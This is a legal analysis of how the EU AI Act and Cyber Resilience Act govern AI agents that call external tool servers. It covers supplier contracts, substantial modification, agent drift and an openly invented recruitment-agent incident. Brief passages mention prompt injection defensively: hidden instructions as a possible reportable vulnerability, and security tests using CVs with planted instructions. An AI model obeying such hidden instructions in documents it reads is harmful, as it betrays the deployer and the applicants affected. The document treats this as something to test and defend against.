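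Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems. A provider that releases an agent in those nine days would be safer proving compliance with Article 15 directly. The CRA's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents within 24 hours and provide more detail within 72 hours. It is unclear when a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions becomes a reportable vulnerability, since there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

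Whether the CRA covers an agent depends partly on how the provider supplies it. The Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026 distinguishes software that users install from software they only access remotely. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* contrasts a phone app, which is a product, with a web application used only through a browser, which generally is not. If caseworkers use the benefits agent only through a browser, it probably falls outside the CRA, in which case its provider cannot rely on Article 42(3).

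The same distinction applies to tool servers:

- A server program that the office buys and installs on its own computers is normally a product under the CRA.
- A remote server that the agent's provider developed for its installed agent is part of that product if the agent needs it to perform one of its functions.
- A payment company's independent online service is normally outside the CRA. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the EU's network security directive, known as NIS2, covers cloud services from medium-sized and large companies.
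- A free, open-source server program that its developer does not monetise is also outside. But a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product must exercise due diligence, as Orrick notes, and its own product must comply in full.

Connecting an installed agent to a new server may also be a substantial modification under the CRA, which would then treat the agent as a new product. Addleshaw Goddard reports that an update may qualify if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, in ways the original risk assessment did not foresee. The AI Act has its own test for substantial modifications, so the provider has to assess the same update twice.

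If the payment company's server is outside the CRA and the company is not the provider of a high-risk system, neither the CRA nor Article 15 directly sets a security standard for the server. The agent's provider must still make the agent resilient to whatever the server returns, and it depends on other law and its contract with the payment company for the security of the server itself.

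## Who is responsible for the tool server

The provider of a high-risk AI system is responsible under the AI Act for the whole system, including parts bought from other companies. Article 16 requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and makes no exception for a bought-in model, database or tool. If the benefits agent underpays 400 families because the payment company's server rounds every amount down, the agent's provider has to explain why its tests missed the error.

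But a provider can't see inside another company's server without that company's help. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between them. Like the rest of Article 25, it starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, so no authority has yet ruled on how it works. The answers below are arguments from the text, the recitals and early commentary.

### The written agreement

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the wording in force since July 2026. The agreement is between the provider and any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in the high-risk system. It must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

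For the payment company, the necessary information would include the deadline for cancelling a payment. A cancel function is a capability, and a test account that moves no real money is technical access. Assistance could mean an engineer helping find out why a payment went to the wrong family.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament negotiators wanted to extend the cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final Omnibus added the words "AI model" and a fine, although the fine may not apply to a company that only runs a tool server.

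In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) argues that the supplier has to answer a provider's request only if the provider needs the answer to meet a specific obligation. The payment company would have to disclose its cancellation deadline but not the code of its fraud filter. Schnurr also suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more when a tool affects the system's risks more. A postcode lookup might then need a one-page agreement, and a payment server a long one.

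Trade secrets also limit the duty, but Article 25(5) protects them only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, so a supplier under paragraph 4 has to rely on recital 88 and on other law. For very sensitive material, such as unpatched vulnerabilities, Schnurr proposes that a trusted third party check the information and give the provider only the result. The supplier could also send the information to an authority, but Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this.

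The agreement needs terms for each of the four duties:

- **Data governance (Article 10):** the operator states where its records come from, their known gaps and errors, and whether the provider may reuse replies for testing or training.
- **Logging (Article 12):** the operator logs each call with the shared identifier and its actual effect, keeps the log for an agreed period, and supplies extracts on request.
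- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the operator states which actions it can cancel or reverse, until when, and whom to contact in an emergency.
- **Cybersecurity (Article 15):** the operator announces changes to its tools in advance, reports vulnerabilities and intrusions within a fixed time, and permits security tests.

The terms on data, logging and cybersecurity build on categories Schnurr proposes. Schnurr does not work out a list for human oversight, but the stop procedure for the benefits agent shows why one is necessary, since a caseworker can't cancel 400 payments if nobody has agreed how to do it.

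Some of these terms must require the operator to act without being asked, because a provider cannot ask about a change it does not know about. Others need only let the provider request information, such as the log of one call when it is investigating a complaint.

The provider remains responsible after signing the agreement. The payment company may promise to compensate the provider for losses, but an authority can still fine the provider if the agent breaches the Act. A large payment company may also refuse to negotiate with a small software firm. Article 25(4) requires both of them to make the agreement, but the Act has no procedure for making a reluctant supplier sign. Standard terms that offer the service "as is" are in writing, but they don't specify the help the provider needs. The firm would then have to find another supplier or sell the agent without that tool.

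### Whose server counts as a supply

The easiest case is a paid server that the provider chose and built into its agent. The payment company supplies a service that the agent uses, and the two companies already have a contract where they can put the terms.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the provider signed up online and the server's operator does not know that a high-risk system is calling it. Schnurr thinks the duty should apply only when the supplier has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers should also be able to rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their own conduct shows that they knew of and accepted it. Otherwise, rules meant for high-risk AI could spread to ordinary web services such as search engines.

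The worry is reasonable, but neither limit is in the text. Article 25(2) lets the original maker of a system opt out of helping a later provider, but Article 25(4) has no opt-out, and the legislators did not add one when they amended both paragraphs in July 2026. Schnurr's limits are therefore proposals for the Commission's guidance. They would also benefit large technology companies, and CERRE discloses that its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the paper's series support or input. Until an authority decides, a provider should assume it needs an agreement with every operator whose server it builds in. If an operator's terms forbid high-risk use, the provider should choose another server.

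Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components accessible to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the provider downloads an open-source calendar server and runs it on its own computers, the volunteers who wrote it owe the provider nothing under that provision. The provider remains fully responsible for the server as part of its agent, but it can read the code, keep the logs and decide when to update.

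If a company runs the same program as a paid online service, it is doubtful that the exemption applies, though no authority has ruled on this. The company could argue that it is covered because the exemption includes the word "services". But the licence gives people rights over the code, and the provider is paying for a running service whose logs and updates it does not control. Exempting the company would remove help where the provider needs it. Schnurr observes that web services are often free of charge but typically not available under an open-source licence.

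**A server that the deployer connects later.** A year after buying the benefits agent, the welfare office connects it to a translation company's server. The agent's provider has never dealt with this company. Article 25(4) covers tools "used or integrated" in the system, which is broad enough to include the server. However, Recital 88 describes parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", and the purpose of Article 25(4) is to help the provider comply.

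The narrower reading is more sensible, because a provider can't make an agreement about a connection it doesn't know exists. On that reading, the translation company is not a supplier under Article 25(4), and nobody has to sign an agreement with it unless the office becomes the provider. The original provider can reduce this gap by listing the permitted servers in its instructions, which the office must follow. If the provider sells the agent with a catalogue of ready-made connections, an authority could well decide that the provider has incorporated all of them, but this question is also open.

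If the provider built the translation server into the agent and the server uses a language model, Article 25(4) clearly covers the server's operator, because it applies to both AI systems and AI models. DATUREX's *Recital 85* adds that providers of general-purpose AI systems should cooperate closely with the providers of high-risk systems that contain them. The operator may also be the provider of a high-risk system itself, as a credit bureau is when its server calculates credit scores.

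The company that made the translation server's model is a harder case, because the agent's provider has no contract with it and may not know its name. Read literally, Article 25(4) might require an agreement with this company as well. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the provider contracts with the server's operator and the operator gets the necessary information from the model maker. This is much more practical, but Schnurr concedes that the paragraph barely covers the companies further up the chain. The provider should therefore require the operator, by contract, to pass on the model maker's information.

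The open-source exemption is also narrower here. It does not cover general-purpose models or mention AI systems, so a developer who releases a server containing a general-purpose model as free, open-source software may still have the duty.

A provider selling the benefits agent in the EU needs an agreement with a payment company in the United States just as it would with one in France. It is less certain whether the Act binds the payment company itself, because Article 2 lists the parties to whom the Act applies, including providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but does not list suppliers of tools.

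That omission affects French suppliers as much as American ones. Location matters more in practice, because an EU authority will find it harder to get logs from abroad and the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data. If the American server is an AI system and its output is used in the EU, its operator may fall under the Act directly as a provider.

### How a deployer or another company becomes the provider

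Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it does any of the following:

- **(a)** It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A consultancy that resells the benefits agent under its own brand becomes the provider, although the companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.
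- **(b)** It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. The welfare office might do this by letting an agent that was assessed only for drafting proposals send refusals by itself.
- **(c)** It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. An office that sets up a general writing assistant to decide on benefit claims does this.

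The original company then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but remains the provider for its other customers. The welfare office has to produce the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and meet all the requirements, even though someone else wrote the software, and few such offices could do this alone.

Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to help. The Omnibus added that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For the benefits agent, a list of failure modes might show that the agent often misreads irregular income, which the office would otherwise have to discover from complaints.

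The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exception makes sense for (c) but hardly for (a) and (b), where the system is already high-risk. The maker of the writing assistant could use the exception to refuse to hand over anything. The office would then be responsible for a system it cannot inspect. It would do better to buy a product intended for benefit claims.

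Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out two further gaps. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The provider might therefore keep sending updates designed for the unmodified version, and one could disable a safeguard the office had added. It is also unclear whether a maker that has validly opted out under Article 25(2) could still owe help under Article 25(4) if another company builds its system into a high-risk product.

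Article 25(1)(c) is harder to apply to agents. An office worker might ask a general agent to "clear the inbox", and the agent might start assessing benefit claims because the inbox is full of them. Schnurr considers the provision poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's behaviour without anyone choosing it. The office is still the deployer and is in the best position to prevent this because it can limit the agent's tools, but the provision does not clearly make the office the provider.

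### When a new tool requires a new assessment

A new tool is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) only if it meets two tests: the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment, and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The answer therefore depends on both the tool and the assessment:

| Change to the benefits agent | Foreseen? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
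| The office switches on a mail tool that the provider has already tested | Yes | Covered by the original tests | No |
| The provider adds a second address-lookup server | Yes, if the assessment set criteria for such servers and this one meets them | Small | Probably not |
| The provider adds a tool that sends payments | No | Oversight, logging and security all need new measures | Yes |
| The office connects a web search tool against the instructions | No | Outsiders can reach the agent, and data can leave it | Very probably, and the office becomes the provider |

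Schnurr lists adding external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks and so affect compliance. The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product law, which the Commission explains in its non-binding Blue Guide. According to Schnurr, a new assessment under the Blue Guide need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. A provider that adds a payment tool could then test the payments and keep its earlier results on how well the agent reads payslips.

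With an agent, though, it is hard to know what a new tool leaves unaffected. Adding a payment tool, for example, may change how often the model chooses its other tools. The provider should rerun at least a sample of its old tests before relying on their results.

Providers can also influence the outcome by how broadly they write the original assessment. An assessment that covers "address-lookup servers that return only a street, town and postcode" allows for later additions that the provider can realistically test in advance. One that covers "any MCP server" nominally covers every later addition, but nobody can test the agent with every server that might exist, so an authority should not accept it as a plan.

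Small additions can also build up, as when a harmless-looking web search tool is added alongside one that reads medical letters. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to compliance costs. The cost seems justified for agents, because the danger often comes from the combination of tools.

### When the operator changes its server without notice

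Suppose the payment company moves its cancellation deadline from 6 p.m. to noon without telling anyone. The welfare office's stop procedure no longer works, because it relied on cancelling payments in the afternoon. The provider did not foresee the change, and the change affects compliance with Article 14. The new deadline is a substantial modification only if it is also "a change to an AI system", which depends on whether the server is part of the system.

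If the server is part of the system, the provider needs a new conformity assessment because of a change another company made. Because Article 25(1)(b) applies to any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification, the payment company might also become the provider of the benefits agent by changing a deadline, and would then be responsible for a product it has never seen.

If the server is part of the agent's surroundings, the system has not changed and needs no new assessment. This is the better reading for an independent service with many customers, because it avoids making the payment company the provider. This reading also fits the duty in Article 15(4) to cope with errors in the system's environment. A server that the provider runs solely for its own agent is much more naturally part of the system.

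This reading leaves responsibility unresolved in one of Schnurr's examples. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and one calculates a risk score that others use. Its vendor recalibrates the score in a planned update that is not a substantial modification. Two of the other systems now receive scores outside the range for which their vendors validated them, and the system that warns of deteriorating patients may become less accurate although nobody has changed it. Schnurr does not settle who should be responsible, and no authority has decided either question.

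The provider cannot ignore the new deadline under either reading, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. The provider must monitor the agent after release and correct it if it no longer complies. If the correction is to make the agent hold payments overnight, that is certainly a change to the system, and the provider must apply both tests to it. A contract that requires 30 days' notice of changes would let the provider do this before the stop procedure fails.

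### Can an agent that drifts comply?

An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has updated the agent or its servers. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. Choosing among documented tools is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Retraining on data from live use may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is emergent drift, for example when notes from earlier cases build up in an agent's memory and gradually change how it handles new ones.

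From this they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced cannot be lawfully placed on the EU market. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. A provider must show that its system meets the requirements, and the conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour.
2. A change that takes the system outside this range and affects compliance requires a new assessment.
3. An agent can leave the range without an update.
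4. If the provider cannot trace the drift, it cannot distinguish it from normal variation between runs, so it does not know whether the agent is still within the range.
5. A provider that does not know this cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness, or monitor it properly after release.

One objection to Premise 2 is that drift may not be a "change to an AI system". If the model, tools and memory are the same as on the day of release, surprising behaviour may only mean that the original tests were incomplete. Nannini and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the Blue Guide's test was made for separate updates rather than continuous adaptation, and call the mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. Even if drift does not count as a modification, an agent that becomes less accurate may breach the Act, because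 Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life.

Premise 4 is too strong if it means that a provider has to explain every change. Statistics can often separate drift from chance. Suppose the benefits agent proposed refusing 20% of applications when the provider assessed it. With a refusal rate *p* and *n* independent decisions, the observed rate will stay within this distance of *p* about 95% of the time:

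$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 600 decisions in a day, the distance is 3.2 percentage points, so a single day at 22% is unremarkable. For 12,000 decisions over 20 working days, it is 0.7 points, so a rate of 22% is strong evidence of a change. The applicants could have changed rather than the agent. To check, the provider can give the agent the same 500 invented applications every month, with a copy of its current memory and fixed replies from the servers. If the results change by more than they normally vary between repeated runs, the agent has drifted.

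These checks have limits. If the agent refuses more self-employed applicants and fewer employees, the overall refusal rate may stay at 20%, so the provider has to monitor groups separately, and it can do that only for groups it has thought of. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured drift in multi-agent systems and found that performance did not decline in a straight line. The study shows that drift is measurable, but also that a steady first month does not guarantee a steady second one.

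One objection to premise 5 is that the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, not certainty. A provider that doesn't know why its agent changed might still be able to show that error rates stayed within the limits the provider set. Nannini and colleagues could reply that there are hardly any validated methods for evaluating multi-agent systems, so the limits themselves may be unreliable. This reply is convincing for agents with lasting memory and an open list of tools, but much weaker for an agent that starts every case with an empty memory, uses six fixed tools and runs on a fixed version of its model.

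The conclusion is sound, but it applies less widely than it first appears to, because providers can often make drift traceable. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated copies of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment. They also recommend a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification. A provider that finds this too expensive for an agent with lasting memory can remove the memory.

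The argument is also out of date about when the requirements apply. In April 2026, before the postponement, Nannini and colleagues called the essential requirements "already binding" and described their conclusion as the current legal position. But the requirements for high-risk systems did not apply then either, and another passage in the paper limits the claim to systems released after the applicable dates. Until 2 December 2027, Articles 9 to 15 do not prevent a company from selling an untraceable benefits agent, although other laws may.

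Some of these agents may stay outside the rules for longer, because a system released before the cut-off loses its exemption only if its design changes significantly. An agent whose behaviour drifts as its memory fills up arguably still has the same design. If so, a private lender could keep using an exempt loan agent whose behaviour no longer resembles what its provider tested. The wording allows this, although the legislators probably did not intend it.

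### The missing guidelines

*Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. According to the European Office of Cyprus, the Commission planned separate guidelines on each. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported the timetable, but Schnurr still described the guidelines as forthcoming in June. Neither document appears to be public as of early December 2026.

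Providers that want to release an agent in late 2027 must negotiate with suppliers before then, possibly without official guidance. A cautious provider would seek a written agreement for every server it builds in, list the servers that deployers may add, and record in the original assessment which changes to these servers it has planned for.

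## A worked case: a recruitment agent rejects an applicant through an external server

This case is invented. It takes place in January 2028 and assumes that the AI Act has not changed since December 2026. It involves three companies and one applicant:

- A retail chain is hiring staff for new stores in one EU country and receives about 500 applications a day. It is the deployer.
- A software firm sells the recruitment agent that the chain uses. It is the provider, and it built the agent on another company's language model.
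- A tracking company runs the applicant-tracking server, which stores the applications and sends letters to applicants.
- Karin Holm, a stock controller, applies for a job at the chain.

The agent compares each application with the job's minimum requirements, ranks the applicants who meet them and proposes rejecting the rest. When a recruiter approves a rejection, the agent calls the tracking server, which sends the letter. Nannini and colleagues list an agent with nearly the same tasks among their common agent types and place it under point 4(a) of Annex III, with the full high-risk duties.

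On 19 January the agent proposes rejecting Holm and a recruiter approves. The rejection is a mistake, because Holm meets the requirements.

### Before sale

The provider released the agent on 6 December 2027, four days after the Annex III rules began to apply. If it had released the same version on 1 December, the agent would have been exempt.

Nannini and colleagues consider a full inventory the provider's basic compliance task. It covers the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This agent's inventory is short. It reads applications, changes an applicant's status and triggers letters, all on one server. The provider can then prepare the following evidence:

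| Article | What the provider does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tests the rankings for different groups, including people returning from parental leave | Test report with the size of each group |
| 12 | Links each call to the server's reply and the recruiter's decision | Sample log from the final test |
| 14 | Builds an approval screen and holds each letter until 8 a.m. on the next working day | Trial in which recruiters look for planted errors |
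| 15 | Limits the agent's account to open vacancies and tests it with CVs that contain hidden instructions | Security test results |
| 17 | Writes a procedure for reporting serious incidents | The procedure, with a named contact |
| 25(4) | Agrees terms with the tracking company, including 30 days' notice of changes | Signed contract |

The chain has none of these duties because it bought a finished product. If it had built its own CV-sifting agent, it would have needed everything in the table, because creating one can make an organisation a provider (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

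### Setting up the agent

The chain starts using the agent on 10 January. The chain requires applicants to have been employed for at least 24 of the past 36 months, and it counts parental and sick leave as employment. The agent reads each applicant's total from the `months_employed` field on the tracking server. Because the chain chose the field, it has some control over the input data, so Article 26(4) requires it to check that the field is relevant. A written definition of the field and a comparison with some real applications would be good evidence of that check.

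Under Article 26(2), the chain assigns trained recruiters to review the agent's proposed rejections and plans two minutes for each. The agent normally proposes rejecting 30% of applicants, or 150 a day, so the reviews take five hours a day. Training records and a staff rota would show that the recruiters are trained and have time scheduled for the reviews.

The instructions for use require the chain to compare the rejection rate with its usual level every day. In the first week, the daily check raises two alarms, both caused by an advertising campaign that attracted many unqualified applicants. The chain then switches to a weekly check on Mondays. This breaches Article 26, because the chain no longer monitors the agent as instructed. The changed setting and its date are evidence of the breach.

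An employer must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace (Article 26(7)). The duty matters here if existing staff apply for the new jobs through the same agent. A dated notice to the works council and the staff would be enough to prove that the employer informed them.

The chain does not need a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27. For recruitment systems, only public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out. A city or public hospital using the same agent would have to assess its effects on applicants' rights before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission has published a draft template for these assessments, and the template will be compulsory once it is final. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the draft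 is open for comments until 15 January 2027.

### The moment of the call

Holm has worked for the same company since 2019 and was on parental leave for 14 of the past 36 months. On the afternoon of 19 January, a recruiter sees this screen:

> **Proposed action:** Reject applicant 20417 for the post of stock controller. The server will send the letter tomorrow at 8 a.m. You can cancel until then.
>
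> **Reason:** 22 months of employment in the past 36. The job requires 24.
>
> **Source:** `months_employed`, tracking server, read today at 13:58.
>
> **From the CV:** Stock controller, March 2019 to present. Parental leave, September 2026 to October 2027.
>
> **Known limitation:** The agent does not compare the server's figures with the CV.
>
> **Options:** Reject / Keep in the process / Ask a colleague / Stop all rejections

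The screen contains enough information to reveal the mistake. Someone who has held the same job since 2019 has 36 months of employment under the chain's definition, not 22. But the recruiter has 63 more cases waiting and approves the rejection after 41 seconds. The agent then calls the server, and the host writes this log record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Case and applicant | Vacancy 731, applicant 20417 |
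| Action identifier | `a7f3-91c0` |
| Versions | Agent 1.0.4, model release of 2 November 2027, chain's settings of 17 January 2028 |
| Data used | `months_employed` = 22, read at 13:58:40 |
| Rule applied | Minimum of 24 months |
| Human decision | Recruiter 8 approved at 14:06:09; screen open for 41 seconds; 63 cases waiting |
| Tool and arguments | `reject_candidate`; applicant 20417; reason "experience"; letter 3; send on 20 January at 08:00 |
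| Tool description | Same as the version the provider approved |
| Permission used | Agent's own account, vacancy 731 only |
| Reply | Accepted at 14:06:12, job number 55812 |
| Actual effect | Letter delivered on 20 January at 08:00:17 |

Logs in Kainan and Hershman's format record a call and its result as separate events linked by an identifier. The record above combines them for easier reading. The last row comes from the tracking company's server, because the agent's side could record only that the server had accepted the request.

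The provider must have built the agent so that it can create this record (Article 12), and the chain must keep its copy (Article 26(6)). The recruiter's decision is part of the human oversight that Articles 14 and 26(2) require. The record is good evidence that somebody approved the rejection, but the 41 seconds and the queue of 63 cases suggest that this person did not check it carefully.

### The change on the server

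The night before Holm's rejection, the tracking company changed how its server calculates `months_employed`. The field used to count all months under an employment contract, but now it leaves out months on leave. Its name, format and description stayed the same, and the tracking company told nobody about the change.

From 19 to 21 January, the agent processes 1,500 applications and wrongly proposes rejecting 183 people who have taken leave. Recruiters notice the contradiction in three files and correct them, but do not tell anyone that the figures look wrong. The other 180 people, 150 women and 30 men, receive a rejection. The pool contains 750 women and 750 men, so the fault has excluded 20% of the women and 4% of the men.

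Several safeguards could have caught the change:

| Safeguard | Responsible | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Tracking company, under its contract | Would have prevented the fault, but the company sent no notice |
| Check for changed tool descriptions | Provider | None, because the description stayed the same |
| Daily test with an invented applicant | Provider | Would have stopped the agent before the first real application |
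| Comparison with dates in the CV | Provider | Would have flagged the first affected applicant |
| Approval by a recruiter | Chain | Caught three of 183 errors |
| Daily check of the rejection rate | Chain | Would have raised an alarm on the first evening |

The daily test would have been the simplest. The provider stores a record on the server for an invented applicant who spent 36 months under contract, 14 of them on leave. Each morning, ordinary software reads the record and blocks all rejections unless `months_employed` is 36. On 19 January the server would have returned 22, so the software would have blocked all rejections.

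The daily check of the rejection rate would have worked too. With 500 applications a day and a usual rate of 30%, the daily rate should fall between 26% and 34% on about 95% of days. On 19 January it was 42%, so the chain could have cancelled that day's letters before 8 a.m. the next day. The weekly check found the problem on Monday 24 January, an hour after the server had sent the last of the 180 letters.

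The chain clearly breached its duties by replacing the daily check. The provider's position is less certain. Its agent rejected people on the basis of one number from an outside server, and the screen displayed a warning that the agent did not compare this number with the CV. An authority could reasonably find that the agent did not meet Article 15(4), which requires it to be "as resilient as possible" to inconsistencies in its environment. The provider could argue that nobody can foresee every change another company might make. The tracking company may have broken its contract, but the Act does not directly require it to announce the change.

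### Who must stop, correct and report

The chain must act first, by suspending use under Article 26(5). That duty concerns risks from using the agent as instructed. The chain had not followed the instructions on monitoring, but the duty still applies because the fault would have occurred even if it had followed them. If the chain has also identified a serious incident, Article 26(5) in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authority.

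| Date | Who acts | What they must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Chain | Suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authority (Article 26(5)) | Time at which it blocked the agent's account; copies of its messages |
| From 24 January | Provider | Investigate the cause with the chain, inform the authority and start corrective action (Article 20) | Investigation file and notices to other customers |
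| As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and by 8 February at the latest | Provider | Report the serious incident (Article 73(2)) | Receipt from the authority |
| After the report | Provider | Complete the investigation, assess the risk and correct the fault (Article 73(6)) | Risk assessment and test results |
| Within seven days of receiving the report | Authority | Take appropriate measures (Article 73(8)) | Its decision |

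Suspending use means recruiters process applications without the agent. Ignoring the faulty field while the agent keeps ranking people would not be enough, because nobody yet knows whether other fields have changed. The chain must also ask the tracking company to cancel any letters still in its queue.

Under Article 20, if the provider has reason to consider that the agent does not comply with the Act, it must immediately bring the agent into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the provider becomes aware that the agent presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authority. The provider therefore cannot delay these steps until it knows whether the agent or the tracking server was at fault.

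It also has to consider any other employers that connect the agent to the same tracking server, because they may have been rejecting people for the same reason since 19 January. A warning on 24 January could let those employers stop before their recruiters approve more rejections.

Correcting the system quickly conflicts with preserving evidence. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this broadly, listing software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the factors to consider. The provider should therefore block the agent's access to the server, save copies of the agent, its settings and the logs, and inform the authority before installing a correction.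 This need not take more than a day, because Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report.

To correct the error, the agent could calculate months of employment from the dates in the application and stop if the result differs from the server's figure. The provider would have to test this change with applicants who have taken different kinds of leave and check whether it is a substantial modification.

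The chain can also use the logs to find the people it wrongly rejected, by selecting all rejections since 19 January with the reason "experience" and recalculating each figure from the applicant's dates. If the log had contained only the decision and not the number 22, recruiters would have had to review all 630 rejections from those three days.

The chain should then reopen the 180 applications and keep enough posts vacant to give the applicants a fair chance. But Articles 20, 26(5) and 73 focus on the AI system and do not expressly require an employer to reconsider anyone. An applicant who wants the decision changed has to rely mainly on employment equality law and data protection law.

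### Is this a serious incident?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- **(a)** a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- **(b)** a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **(c)** a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- **(d)** serious harm to property or the environment

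Only (c) is relevant to the 180 rejections. EU equality law prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment, including less favourable treatment of a woman because of maternity leave. It also prohibits apparently neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. The fault excluded women at five times the rate of men, and the chain could hardly justify the rule because it had never wanted to apply it.

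DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticised. The Commission's guidance, which is meant to help, was due under the Act by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. After the Omnibus postponed the reporting duty for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still listed the guidance as a draft, and no final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

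The provider could raise three objections to reporting. The first is that the tracking server malfunctioned, not the agent. The European Commission's draft guidance proposes a broad test, under which a malfunction includes any failure to perform as intended, and an indirect cause is enough if the harm would not have occurred without it. The provider intended the agent to reject people who missed the minimum, but the agent proposed rejecting people who met it. One of the draft's examples of indirect harm is a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender, leaving the employer to consider only the rest.

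The provider could also blame the recruiters, since the draft excludes incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors". But approving a plausible proposal too quickly is an expected error, because Article 14 requires providers to design for automation bias.

Its best objection concerns scale. In its draft, the European Commission says a provider should have to report a breach under (c) only if it significantly interferes with fundamental rights "on a large scale". The draft gives no number, and 180 applicants to one employer may seem few. Article 3(49)(c) does not contain this condition. The Commission derives it from the word "serious" and wants to spare authorities reports that need no action.

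The failure is nevertheless a serious incident. It excluded a fifth of all female applicants over three days, and the draft's examples of reportable breaches include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender. Correcting the decisions a week later does not change this, because the breach has already happened and some of the posts may no longer be open.

The answer would probably be different if the server had changed a field unrelated to a protected characteristic. If it had started giving notice periods in days instead of weeks, the agent might also have wrongly rejected 180 people. That would be unfair, and would probably breach the GDPR's accuracy principle, but it would be hard to describe as a significant interference with fundamental rights on a large scale. The chain would still have to stop using the agent if it presented a risk, and the provider would still have to correct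 any breach of Article 15.

### How long the provider has to report

The 15-day period is a maximum. Article 73(2) requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Someone in the chain becomes aware of the incident on 24 January, so the last possible day is 8 February. If the provider establishes the link on 25 January, it should report then. The limit is ten days if a person has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

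The two-day limit may apply if the same fault affected employers in other countries. One form of widespread infringement is an unlawful practice with common features that one operator commits at the same time in at least three member states, harming the collective interests of individuals. The provider's failure to check the field could qualify if it led to discrimination in three countries. However, the European Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether equal treatment in recruitment counts. A provider with customers in several countries would be safest sending a short initial report by 26 January.

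The report goes to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the maker of the language model had also sold the agent, the report would go to the Commission's AI Office instead (Article 75(1a)). If the incident breached fundamental rights, the national authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, which may include the country's equality body.

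If the chain cannot reach the provider, it may have to submit the report itself, even though it knows much less about how the agent works. Under the draft, a deployer should inform the provider within 24 hours and can treat the provider as unreachable if it does not answer within another 24. The chain should therefore have the provider's emergency contact before it starts using the agent.

### What Holm can demand

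Article 26(11) requires the chain to inform applicants that they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system, even when the system only assists a human decision. The paragraph does not set a time or form for the notice, but a sentence on the application page, before applicants submit their data, would be the most useful. A dated copy of the page would serve as evidence. The paragraph does not require the chain to give reasons for a rejection, so Holm's letter could comply with it while stating only that she lacked experience.

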